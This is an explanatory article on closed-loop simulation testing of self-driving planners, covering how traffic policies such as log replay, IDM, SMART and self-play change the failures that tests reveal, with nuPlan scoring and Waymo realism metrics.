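# Closed-loop simulation of self-driving policies: how the choice of ego and traffic policies changes the failures that tests reveal

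## How a closed-loop driving test works

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next. In a closed-loop driving test, the planner controls one simulated car, the ego, and drives it towards a goal among other simulated road users. The loop is closed because the ego's movements change the scene, and the planner must then respond to the changed scene. Developers do much of this testing in simulation because real drives, as Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, are costly and risky and never repeat exactly.

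The planner is the ego policy. The traffic policy moves the other road users, and it may be a recording of real traffic, a hand-written rule or a neural network. A scenario is a starting scene with a map and a goal, and an episode is one simulated run of it. Every episode pairs one ego policy with one traffic policy, but papers tend to report the result under the planner's name alone, treating the traffic as part of the environment.

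### One step of the simulation

Simulators commonly advance in steps of a tenth of a second. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark, in which the planner receives the current state of the surrounding road users, the map and the route, and returns a trajectory, a series of positions and headings for the next few seconds. A controller works out the steering and acceleration that would follow the trajectory most closely, and a simple model of vehicle motion computes where the car ends up, so the car cannot make an impossible swerve even if the trajectory includes one. The traffic policy moves the other vehicles. The simulator then passes the updated scene to the planner and the traffic policy.

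Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, write the same step as a product of two probabilities:

$$p(o_t \mid o_{<t}) = \pi(o_t^{\text{ego}} \mid o_{<t}) \; q(o_t^{\text{env}} \mid o_{<t})$$

Here $o_t$ is the scene at step $t$, $o_{<t}$ is all earlier scenes, $\pi$ is the ego policy and $q$ is the traffic policy. Their challenge, a competition for traffic models, accepts only entries that have this form and use the updated scene at every step. Their example of a program that breaks the rules computes the ego's whole future from the opening scene, then every other car's future from the same scene. The two policies are still separate, but no car responds to what another car does after the start.

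### Why errors accumulate only in the closed loop

An open-loop test has no feedback of this kind. It gives the planner a frame from a recorded human drive and measures how far the planned trajectory is from the one the human drove. The usual measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned points and the human's. At the next frame the ego is back on the human's path whatever the planner proposed, so a bad plan affects the score only on its own frame.

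In a closed-loop test, the car's errors carry over into its later positions. If it leaves a junction at 10 metres per second pointing 2° too far to the right, it is about a metre off its line three seconds later, and the planner has to correct from a position that the human driver never occupied. That is hard for a planner that learned by imitating people. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a policy that strays from the expert's behaviour can enter states that are rare in its training data, and its errors then compound until it leaves the route or hits something.

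*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on turns at junctions. When a driving model was placed at positions from recorded drives, its plans strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of the frames inside a junction. When the same model drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12%. Four models whose plans succeeded on 86–95% of recorded turns completed between 9% and 68% of turns in closed loop, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the closed-loop pass rule was more lenient. Rotating the car by only 4° at the junction entry, towards the side on which the model was weak, made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise completed. Only about a tenth of the failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle, so a planner can fail in closed loop with little influence from traffic.

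The two kinds of test can put planners in opposite orders. In the nuPlan results of Karnchanachari and colleagues, UrbanDriver, a neural planner that imitates human driving, scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop with replayed traffic. A planner built on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car ahead, scored 0.30 and 0.73. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found almost no correlation between displacement error and nuPlan's closed-loop score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, report a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven other planners, which at that sample size is indistinguishable from zero. (The seven pairs of figures they print work out nearer to −0.14, which only strengthens their point.)

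Newer open-loop scores agree better with closed-loop results. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan on whether it avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, instead of on its distance from the human driver's path. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked eight planners much as the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive did, with a correlation of 0.90. The sample is small, and the figures come from published papers on systems with different sensors and training data. Still, a well-designed open-loop score may be a fair guide to which planner is better.

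A short test with recorded traffic cannot show how a situation develops. If the ego cuts in front of another car in the first version of NAVSIM, that car keeps to its recorded path. In a simulator with reactive traffic, whose movements respond to the ego, it may brake or swerve. Small flaws in driving can also have larger effects over a longer drive. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly, which loses perhaps 2% of its progress score over four seconds but, over a whole route, misses a green light, waits out the red and eventually runs out of time. They offer this as a plausible reason for the remaining disagreement between short and full-route tests, but do not claim to have demonstrated it.

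### The failure rate belongs to a pairing

Take a set of $N$ scenarios, an ego policy $i$ and a traffic policy $j$. The failure rate is

$$F(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} P(\text{failure} \mid s, i, j)$$

where failure is whatever the tester has fixed in advance, for instance an at-fault collision (one that the benchmark's rules attribute to the ego), leaving the road or not reaching the goal. If both policies are deterministic, each probability is 0 or 1 and a single episode settles it. Otherwise the tester has to estimate it from repeated episodes.

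The probability of any particular episode is the one-step formula multiplied out over all $T$ steps:

$$P(o_1,\dots,o_T \mid s,i,j) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_i(o_t^{\text{ego}} \mid o_{<t}) \; q_j(o_t^{\text{env}} \mid o_{<t})$$

Each ego term depends on $o_{<t}$, which contains everything the traffic did earlier. If one traffic policy is swapped for another, the ego's first move stays the same because the opening scene is the same. From the second step on, the planner may receive different inputs and so may act differently, even though its code hasn't changed. Swapping the ego policy likewise changes what the traffic encounters. The two policies together determine which states the episode visits, and the planner can fail only in those states.

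A planner's failure rate depends on the scenarios and the traffic policy used to test it. The single failure rate that a paper reports for a planner is an average across scenarios under one traffic policy.

An ego's score can change a good deal with the traffic policy. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for an ego that repeats the recorded human drive and so cannot react to anything. On nuPlan's scale from 0 to 100, it scores 94 with replayed traffic, 80 with IDM traffic and 76 with SMART, a neural traffic model that learned from recorded driving. The ego drives the same way each time, but the IDM and SMART cars no longer do what the human driver was responding to. With planners that do react, the spread can be wider. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a rule-based planner called PDM on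 1,000 scenarios selected for heavy interaction. On the paper's own 100-point scale, PDM scored 30 with SMART traffic and 8 with a neural traffic policy set to drive cautiously.

### Object positions or camera images

An object-level simulator gives the planner a map and a list of nearby road users with their positions, headings and speeds. nuPlan and PufferDrive both work this way. PufferDrive, which Distelzweig and colleagues used for their tests, runs roughly 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan. That speed makes it practical to run a planner against many traffic policies. However, such a test cannot reveal perception failures, such as overlooking a cyclist, because the planner receives the road users' coordinates as input.

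Sensor-level simulators render camera images or lidar returns (distance measurements from a laser scanner), so they can test end-to-end systems, which learn to map raw sensor data to a trajectory. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that stores the positions and poses of everyone in the scene and renders both kinds of sensor data from them. The driving model returns a plan, and a tracker moves the ego along it. The other road users then respond to the ego's new position, which gives the next state. Apart from the rendering, this is the same loop as before.

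Rendering, however, adds its own errors. AETHER builds its scenes from recorded drives, and the pictures get worse as the ego moves away from the recording car's path. Li and colleagues measured how well UniAD, a widely used end-to-end model, detected objects. Its score (mean average precision, where 1 is perfect) was 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on rendered images along the recorded path and 0.242 three metres to the side. Other simulators in the comparison did worse. *RECAST* (2026) found that driving outcomes changed when the planner stayed the same and only the way the simulator drew the other cars changed. In effect, $F$ has a third argument, the renderer, and a crash in a sensor-level test may come from a bad picture. Li and colleagues therefore mark each step as trusted or not, according to how far the ego has strayed from the recording. The most common sensor-level benchmark is Bench2Drive,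 with 220 routes in the game-engine simulator CARLA; *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes it as the default for end-to-end models.

### nuPlan and its score

nuPlan, from the self-driving company Motional, is the standard example for object-level planners. It draws its scenarios from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each episode starts from a recorded scene and runs for 15 seconds at 10 steps per second, so the loop repeats 150 times.

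The tester chooses between two traffic modes. In log replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego does. Motional's *2023 nuplan challenge* recommends this mode for comparing planners in the same recorded scenarios, but warns that the simulation can become unrealistic once a planner departs from the recording. In the other mode, the IDM formula controls the other vehicles, so they can brake for the ego. Pedestrians and cyclists follow the recording in both modes.

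Each episode receives a score, which papers usually multiply by 100:

$$\text{score} = M \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{progress} + 4\,\text{speed limit} + 2\,\text{comfort}}{16}$$

TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the ego always stays more than a set time away from hitting another road user at current speeds and headings, and 0 otherwise. Progress compares the distance the ego covered along the route with the distance the human covered. Comfort is 0 if acceleration, turning or jerk exceeds set limits at any point. $M$ is a product of penalties. It is 0 if the ego has an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, leaves the drivable area, drives more than six metres into oncoming traffic or makes too little progress. Hitting a single traffic cone halves it.

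A planner that keeps a safe distance, obeys the speed limit, travels 80% as far as the human driver and brakes too sharply once scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16, or about 81 out of 100. If it also hits a cone, it scores about 41, and if it causes a crash, it scores 0.

An average of these scores doesn't distinguish crashes from slow or uncomfortable driving. One planner could average 90 by crashing in a tenth of the scenarios and driving perfectly in the rest. Another could get the same average by never crashing but losing ten points in every scenario for slowness or discomfort. Studying failures therefore requires the failure counts as well as the score. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving, so a planner that only stays on the road and avoids collisions may outscore one that tries to drive as people do.

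Papers often use two selections of nuPlan scenarios, Val14 and Test14-hard. Val14 has 1,090 scenarios of 14 types, such as lane changes, left turns and waiting for a pedestrian to cross. With that many scenarios, crashing in eleven otherwise perfect episodes lowers a planner's score by about one point. Test14-hard has 280 scenarios. As Hagedorn and colleagues explain, its makers ran PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, on 100 candidates of each type and kept the 20 on which it scored lowest. The scenarios were therefore chosen for being hard for PDM-Closed, which puts it at some disadvantage when it is compared with other planners on this test.

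The other common source of starting scenes is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains more than 100,000 twenty-second recordings of traffic, along with maps and the positions of objects at every tenth of a second. Distelzweig and colleagues took their 1,000 interactive scenarios from it.

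## Choosing the policies that drive the surrounding traffic

nuPlan offers two kinds of traffic, replayed recordings and IDM. BehaviorBench, the test suite that Distelzweig and colleagues built on PufferDrive, offers eight, including a neural network that imitates recorded drivers and others that learned to drive by trial and error. Each kind can bring some planner failures to light and hide others. Each can also cause collisions that would not have happened on a real road.

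### Log replay

Replayed traffic is at least as realistic as any other simulated traffic while the ego stays close to the recorded car's path, because it reproduces what real drivers did, including late turns and abrupt lane changes. A planner that misjudges these maneuvers has failed in an important way.

Replay becomes unreliable when the ego departs from the recording in position, heading or speed, which Montali and colleagues call pose divergence. Suppose the recorded human driver held 15 m/s with another car 12 m behind at the same speed. The planner slows to 10 m/s, perhaps because a pedestrian is standing near the kerb. Ignoring the time taken to slow down, the replayed follower closes at 5 m/s and hits the ego after 12/5 = 2.4 seconds. A real driver could have avoided contact by braking gently, at about 1 m/s² if they responded at once or about 1.8 m/s² if they took a second to respond.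 The collision is therefore an artefact of replay, and similar ones will occur for any planner that drives more slowly than the recorded human with a car close behind.

For this reason, Montali and colleagues say that replay heavily overestimates how aggressive real drivers are. Replay can also make traffic too cooperative, which is easier to overlook. If a recorded driver slowed to let the human driver merge, that car slows for the planner too, even if the planner hesitates or comes in too fast. Drivers behind the ego also never react to it by swerving into the next lane or taking a gap it was slow to fill, so replay hides every failure that begins with another driver's reaction.

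There is still a reasonable case for replaying recorded traffic. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use replay in 800 scenes, which they rebuilt in CARLA from roadside camera footage of 15 intersections in Beijing. The trajectories are real, and the results are reproducible because every planner meets the same traffic. Simulating reactions for everyone in a crowded junction would also make large tests impractically slow. They consider reactive models immature because many imitate trajectories instead of acting on what each car could observe, some become unstable in dense junctions, and no robust criterion exists for whether the interactions are realistic.

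One of Yu and colleagues' examples shows the drawback of replayed traffic. An end-to-end model called VAD accelerates too slowly while going straight through an intersection, and a trailing car runs into it. They attribute the crash to VAD's slowness. That may be fair, since crossing an intersection too slowly is poor driving, but the replayed car can't react, so it would have hit VAD even if a real driver had had plenty of time to brake. Yu and colleagues list the lack of reactions as a limitation and plan to add IDM or learned traffic.

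Recordings also contain errors. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed the Test14-hard scenarios and found a collision rate of 0.4% among the surrounding vehicles, with 4.4% of vehicles leaving the drivable area. These events are probably due to mistakes in the tracked boxes and the map rather than real crashes. A replay test therefore has a small background rate of spurious events, regardless of what the planner does.

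### The Intelligent Driver Model

IDM is the usual way to make traffic react. In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues start each IDM car at its recorded position and speed and keep it on the centre line of its lane. The formula then sets its acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2\bigr), \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ is the speed at which that gap is closing. The tester chooses the rest: the desired speed $v_0$, the time gap $T$, the minimum gap $s_0$, the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable braking rate $b$ and the exponent $\delta$, which controls how acceleration tails off near the desired speed. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up towards $v_0$. Behind another car, its acceleration also depends on how the actual gap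 compares with the desired gap $s^*$, which grows with $v$ and $\Delta v$. In slow, steady traffic the gap settles at about $s_0 + vT$.

In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing used the formula to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. They describe it as collision-free, because in an emergency it makes a car brake harder than necessary. If a car approaching a stationary obstacle needs a deceleration of $d$ to stop in time, the formula gives roughly $d^2/b$. With $b = 2$ m/s², a car that needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8, which brings the situation back under control. But the model has a single lane, so no car in their simulations arrived from the side, and they restricted it to phenomena in which lane changes are unimportant.

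Planner tests are full of cars arriving from the side. Take an IDM car with $a = 1.5$ m/s², $b = 2$ m/s², $v_0 = 15$ m/s, $T = 1.5$ s, $s_0 = 2$ m and $\delta = 4$, travelling at 10 m/s on a clear lane. In the next lane, slightly ahead, the ego is signalling to move over. The formula takes no account of neighbouring lanes, so the IDM car keeps accelerating at 1.2 m/s². Then the ego enters the lane 6 m ahead at 8 m/s, and the numbers become

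$$s^* = 2 + 10\times 1.5 + \frac{10\times 2}{2\sqrt{1.5\times 2}} \approx 22.8 \text{ m}$$

$$\text{acceleration} = 1.5\,\bigl(1-(10/15)^4-(22.8/6)^2\bigr) \approx -20 \text{ m/s}^2$$

Even on a dry road, an ordinary car can brake at only 8 to 10 m/s². To avoid contact, the follower needed to brake at only $2^2/(2\times 6)$, or about 0.33 m/s². Most of the excess braking comes from the short gap rather than the closing speed, since the formula would still have given −11 m/s² if the ego had merged at 10 m/s. A person would ease off and let the gap reopen over several seconds. Other parameters help only a little; those in BehaviorBench ($a = 1$, $b = 3$, $s_0 = 1$) give −12 m/s² for the same cut-in. The parameter $b$ does not cap braking, so a simulator that needs a cap has to add it separately.

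Hagedorn and colleagues point out that planners can exploit such passive traffic. Suppose the ego cuts in at 4 m/s, again 6 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. A human driver who takes a second to react closes the whole gap before braking and hits the ego. The IDM car reacts instantly, so even if the simulator limits its braking to 8 m/s², it matches the ego's speed after closing a little over 2 m. The ego completes the merge, and the test records no collision. A planner that learns by trial and error among IDM cars can learn to cut in this way without anyone intending it, and a test with IDM traffic will then count the maneuver as a success.

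Tests with IDM traffic therefore miss reckless merging, as well as any weakness that would show only against drivers who change lanes, close a gap or respond to a turn signal. Developers can add a separate lane-change rule, such as MOBIL, the best known, but Hagedorn and colleagues note that every manoeuvre then needs its own hand-written logic.

Montali and colleagues call IDM traffic overly accommodating, whereas Peng and colleagues find it uncooperative at junctions. Both descriptions fit the formula, because an IDM car gives way without limit to whatever is directly ahead in its lane but may not react to a car approaching from the side. In an eight-second test with one planner, Peng and colleagues found that IDM vehicles rarely hit one another (0.17%) but collided with the ego more often than replayed vehicles did (2.33% against 1.53%). A difference of less than one percentage point with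 a single planner is weak evidence, but it runs against one of the reasons Karnchanachari and colleagues give for using IDM, which is to reduce false collisions. nuPlan's IDM mode still replays pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model, so a pedestrian can still walk into the side of a stopped car in a test with "reactive" traffic.

### Models that imitate recorded drivers

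A learned traffic model predicts what a human driver would do next. *SMART* (2024) does this much as a language model predicts the next word, but its vocabulary consists of short movements. Each movement covers half a second, and the version that Hagedorn and colleagues added to nuPlan has 1,024 of them. The network uses the map and all road users' recent movements to assign a probability to each possible next movement for every vehicle. The simulator carries out one movement per vehicle and then runs the network again. A prediction takes about 10 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for large tests.

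Unlike IDM cars, SMART cars change lanes and respond to vehicles beside them, so they can expose a planner that relies on other cars staying in their lanes. However, how quickly they respond depends on when the ego acts. In both nuPlan and BehaviorBench, a SMART car completes its half-second movement before the next prediction. If the ego brakes just after an update, a SMART car at 15 m/s travels about another 7 m before it can respond. That delay is within the range of human reaction times.

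Test results also depend on how the simulator chooses among the movements that the traffic model predicts. Hagedorn and colleagues always take the most probable one, so that each run is repeatable. If the model gives a 90% chance that a driver yields and a 10% chance that the driver pushes through, the simulated driver yields every time. *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in its own traffic simulator, where simulations that began with different manoeuvres drift towards the same dominant one when a vehicle keeps following its most likely option. The rare driver who pushes through may be the one on whom the planner fails. Drawing movements at random brings that driver back but requires many runs.

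Like planners that imitate people, these models suffer from compounding errors. Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues measured this in *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, using drone recordings of German highway entries and exits, with about 26 simulated cars in each ten-second scene. One version of the network was trained only to predict the next step from a recorded state. Of its cars, 2.7% crashed, and they were off the road in 6.4% of frames. With IDM and MOBIL, 0.8% of cars crashed and none left the road. A second version of the network was trained by driving the whole ten seconds and learning from the error that had built up. Its crash rate was 0.5%, and its cars were off the road in 0.7% of frames.

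Penalising crashes in training can make simulated traffic crash less often without making it more like human traffic. When Bitzer and colleagues added such a penalty to one of their best models, the collision rate fell from 0.39% to 0.17%, but the cars were off the road about four times as often, and the mismatch between simulated and real accelerations nearly tripled.

These errors matter when testing a planner because a car driven by a learned policy can hit an ego that did nothing wrong. When SMART drove the ego in BehaviorBench's 1,000 interactive scenarios (Interactive1k), it left the road in 3% to 7% of them, depending on the traffic. SMART makes the same kinds of mistake when it drives the surrounding cars.

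Diffusion models learn to remove random noise added to real trajectories. To simulate traffic, they start from noise and gradually turn it into plausible trajectories. A basic version generates the whole future at once, so the traffic can't react to the ego. Peng and colleagues avoid this by giving each moment of each vehicle's trajectory its own noise level, which is near zero for the past and higher for the future. Ten times a second, the ego's actual state replaces the predicted one, and the network removes noise from the rest of the future in a way that fits what the ego just did. Their model collided with the ego at a rate of 1.45%, compared with 8.9% for a diffusion model without such updates.

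Peng and colleagues also report that their traffic matches real driving better than IDM does. On a measure of the difference between simulated and real times to collision, it scored 1.5 and IDM scored 6.2. Part of that advantage arises because only the few vehicles with the highest interaction scores use the model, while the rest replay the recording. The interaction score adds up closeness, difference in speed and difference in heading. A car close behind the ego at the same speed and heading scores only for closeness, so in a busy junction crossing cars may outscore it and it would keep replaying the recording. It could then hit the ego from behind, as in the log-replay example.

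### Self-play policies

Self-play needs no demonstrations of human driving. In BehaviorBench, one small network drives every car in the scene. Each car is rewarded for reaching its goal and penalized for colliding or leaving the road. Distelzweig and colleagues trained the network with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 100 billion steps, which took about 20 hours on eight GPUs. They call the resulting policy PPO.

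Self-play cars get into many kinds of trouble during training and learn to recover, so they should stay competent in odd situations where an imitation policy fails. The PPO policy left the road in only 0.2% of Interactive1k scenarios when driving among copies of itself. But it drives strangely, pointing within 15° of the lane direction on 77% of steps, compared with 96% for an IDM planner in the same traffic. Its reward doesn't encourage staying in lane or driving smoothly. A planner that predicts other cars by assuming they follow lanes may fail in such traffic yet drive well among human drivers.

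Self-play traffic can also hide failures, because cars that are expert at avoiding one another may also avoid a careless ego that a distracted human would hit. Copies of one network that learned together can also develop habits that no human shares. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which maximise reward may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people. The best-known self-play system, GigaFlow, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in traffic made up of its own copies. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach in PufferDrive, with the aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not reach GigaFlow's performance, and their behaviour differed from human driving in several ways.

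Some researchers therefore combine self-play with imitation. SPACeR trains policies through self-play and adds a reward for behaving like a large imitation model. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a small amount of recorded driving makes self-play policies measurably more realistic, though still less realistic than SMART.

### Aggressive, normal and cautious traffic

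One self-play network can also supply many driving styles. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a second policy whose reward varied from car to car and episode to episode. Ten numbers describe the reward, for instance how much a collision costs or how fast the car may go before it incurs a penalty. The network receives those numbers as an input, so it learns to drive in whatever way suits them. A tester can then fix the numbers and get a consistent style. The benchmark has three presets and a mixture of them. These are some of the settings:

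| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which a penalty applies | 45 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Time to collision below which a penalty applies | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s |
| Weight on collisions | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight on comfort | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |

The penalty for a collision is the car's collision weight plus a tenth of its speed in metres per second. In a crash at 10 m/s, the aggressive car loses 1.3 points and the other two lose 4, while reaching the goal earns 1 point. The aggressive car therefore still has a reason to avoid collisions, but a weaker one than the others. The cautious car is also penalized whenever it is less than eight seconds from hitting the car ahead, even if it is closing at only 2 m/s from 15 m away.

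In the scenes that Distelzweig and colleagues show, aggressive cars tailgate and weave past queues. One cautious car waits at the entrance to an intersection for the whole episode, though the recorded driver went straight in. Another cautious car reverses to make room for an aggressive car that is turning across its path. Cautious traffic therefore reveals which planners cannot get around a blockage, but it also creates blockages that few human drivers would cause. Aggressive traffic is better for finding planners that leave too little margin.

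Distelzweig and colleagues checked whether the settings do what their names suggest by changing one at a time while the policy drove the ego among IDM cars. Halving the speed setting from 20 to 10 m/s lowered the mean speed from 9.0 to 6.7 m/s. Cutting the collision weight to a tenth raised at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9%, only about twelve more in 1,000 scenarios. The weight on lane alignment had no clear effect. A similar check would be wise before naming any new preset.

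The names of the three presets, "aggressive", "normal" and "cautious", describe their rewards, not types of human driver, and the normal preset drives more slowly than typical traffic. The aggressive preset came closest to the recorded trajectories, with an average displacement of 5.4 m, because its speed was nearest to that of real traffic. The average displacement was 6.0 m for the normal preset and 14.1 m for the cautious one.

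### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the most widely used test of whether simulated traffic resembles real traffic. A traffic model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. It does this 32 times for each scene, because one starting point can lead to many reasonable outcomes and the recording contains only one. The test then uses the 32 simulations to estimate how probable the recorded outcome is.

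The full scene is too complex for a direct answer, so the challenge breaks it into simpler measurements. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) sorts these into three groups. The kinematic group covers speed, acceleration and their turning equivalents. The interactive group covers distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision, and the map-based group covers distance to the road edge and leaving the road. For each measurement the scorer builds a histogram from the simulations and looks up the recorded value. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the recorded speed, that speed gets a probability of about 0.25. The realism score then combines the measurements:

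$$R = \sum_j w_j\, m_j, \qquad m_j = e^{-\text{NLL}_j}$$

$\text{NLL}_j$ is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities for measurement $j$, so $m_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the recorded behaviour was likely. The scorer averages over road users and scenes, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Collisions have a larger weight than distance to other objects because they are critical for safety (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026).

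Distelzweig and colleagues ran the 2024 version of this score on Interactive1k:

| Traffic | Realism | Kinematic | Interactive | Map-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Normal preset | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Aggressive preset | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Cautious preset | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
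| Self-play PPO | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Random actions | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The recording itself scores only 0.80, probably because a car's speed and acceleration vary during the eight seconds, so its own histogram spreads the probability over several bins. Random actions score 0.41, which leaves a useful range of about 0.4. SMART covers 85% of the distance from random to recorded driving, IDM 67% and self-play PPO 59%. Most of the differences come from the kinematic group, which measures how smoothly and how fast the cars move. IDM, PPO and the three presets score almost the same on the map-based measurements.

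### Realistic on average, untested with an unusual ego

SMART may be the best traffic for testing planners in ordinary scenes. But a planner under test often does not drive like an ordinary driver. It may stop for no visible reason, hesitate halfway through a turn or merge at half the normal speed, and the realism score contains almost no information about how the traffic would respond to such behavior.

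One reason is that the traffic is never tested with an ego policy from another source. In the Waymo challenge, each entry supplies both the simulated ego and the other road users. In the BehaviorBench version, one policy drives every car. SMART's 0.74 therefore applies to SMART traffic around a SMART ego, which behaves much as the recorded driver did.

A harder problem is that there is no right answer to compare with when the ego departs from the recording. The recording shows what the following driver did when the ego drove normally, but not what that driver would have done if the ego had braked hard at the same spot. A model could ignore the ego completely, predict the other cars from the road layout and their past movements, and still score well in scenes where the ego did nothing surprising.

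Averaging scores over all road users can hide poor responses to rare events. Suppose 2% of the road users in a test have to respond to something odd, and the model handles them so badly that they score 0.41, no better than random. If the others score 0.74, the overall score only falls to 0.733. The official score also leaves out some vehicles, since it favours those with long, complete tracks. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds measurements over all moving vehicles, including rates of abnormal events. These detect more bad driving, but they still compare the traffic with ordinary recordings.

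An average score can hide large differences in how policies drive. The aggressive and cautious presets both score 0.68 in the table, although one tailgates and the other may refuse to enter an intersection. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play with human data and 0.68 for self-play alone. But it collided more often than the self-play policies and reached its goals less often.

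A more direct check is to script the ego and watch how the traffic responds. The two worked examples above can serve as first tests. In the first, the ego slows from 15 to 10 m/s with a car 12 m behind it, and a believable follower brakes at 1 or 2 m/s² after a short delay. In the second, the ego moves into a lane 6 m ahead of a faster car, and a believable follower slows gently and lets the gap reopen. Replayed traffic fails the first test and IDM fails the second. SMART and the self-play policies have to be tested, because their realism scores do not show whether they would pass.

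## What happens to planner scores when only the traffic changes

To measure how much the traffic contributes to a planner's score, researchers can keep the planners, starting scenes and scoring rules fixed and replace only the policy that drives the other vehicles. In October 2025, Hagedorn and colleagues ran thirteen published planners in nuPlan, along with an ego that replays the recorded human drive, first among IDM cars and then among SMART cars. In November, Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison between IDM and their own diffusion traffic. Both teams present their traffic as more realistic than IDM and have measurements to support that. Replacing IDM with SMART lowered nearly every planner's score, whereas replacing it with diffusion traffic raised most of the learned planners' scores.

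### Replacing IDM with SMART

Two of the thirteen planners follow hand-written rules. One uses the IDM formula, and the other, PDM-Closed, simulates several candidate trajectories along its lane and picks the one with the best expected score. Four hybrids combine a neural network with similar rules, and six only imitate recorded driving. The last, CaRL, learned by trial and error in the simulator, using 500 million samples according to *CaRL* (2025).

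| Planner | Type | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Test14-hard, IDM | Test14-hard, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human drive | – | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| GameFormer | Hybrid | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| DTPP | Hybrid | 64 | 62 | 47 | 47 |
| PLUTO | Hybrid | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
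| UrbanDriver | Imitation | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 56 | 50 | 43 | 41 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 70 | 65 | 58 | 51 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 55 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |

On Val14 the imitation planners lost 5.17 points on average, the hybrids 3.25 and the rule-based planners 2.0. On Test14-hard the imitation planners lost the least, 2.83 points, while the hybrids lost 4.75 and the rule-based planners 4.5. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation planners deteriorate in simple scenes and rule-based planners in hard ones.

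I doubt the evidence can carry that.

The rule-based average covers only two planners, PDM-Closed and IDM. PDM-Closed lost 4 points on Val14 and 2 on Test14-hard, while the IDM planner lost none on Val14 and 7 on Test14-hard, so the apparent weakness of rule-based planners in hard scenes comes entirely from the IDM planner. The imitation planners also had fewer points to lose on Test14-hard. As a share of the score with IDM traffic, the losses on that set were 5.6% for imitation planners, 6.5% for rule-based planners and 7.1% for hybrids. These differences are too small to say much about types of planner.

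Hagedorn and colleagues attribute much of the general fall in scores to IDM's passivity: IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early, which planners exploit. But the replayed human drive also lost 4 and 5 points, and a fixed recording cannot exploit passive traffic. Some of the fall must therefore come from SMART cars appearing where the recorded driver never had to deal with them.

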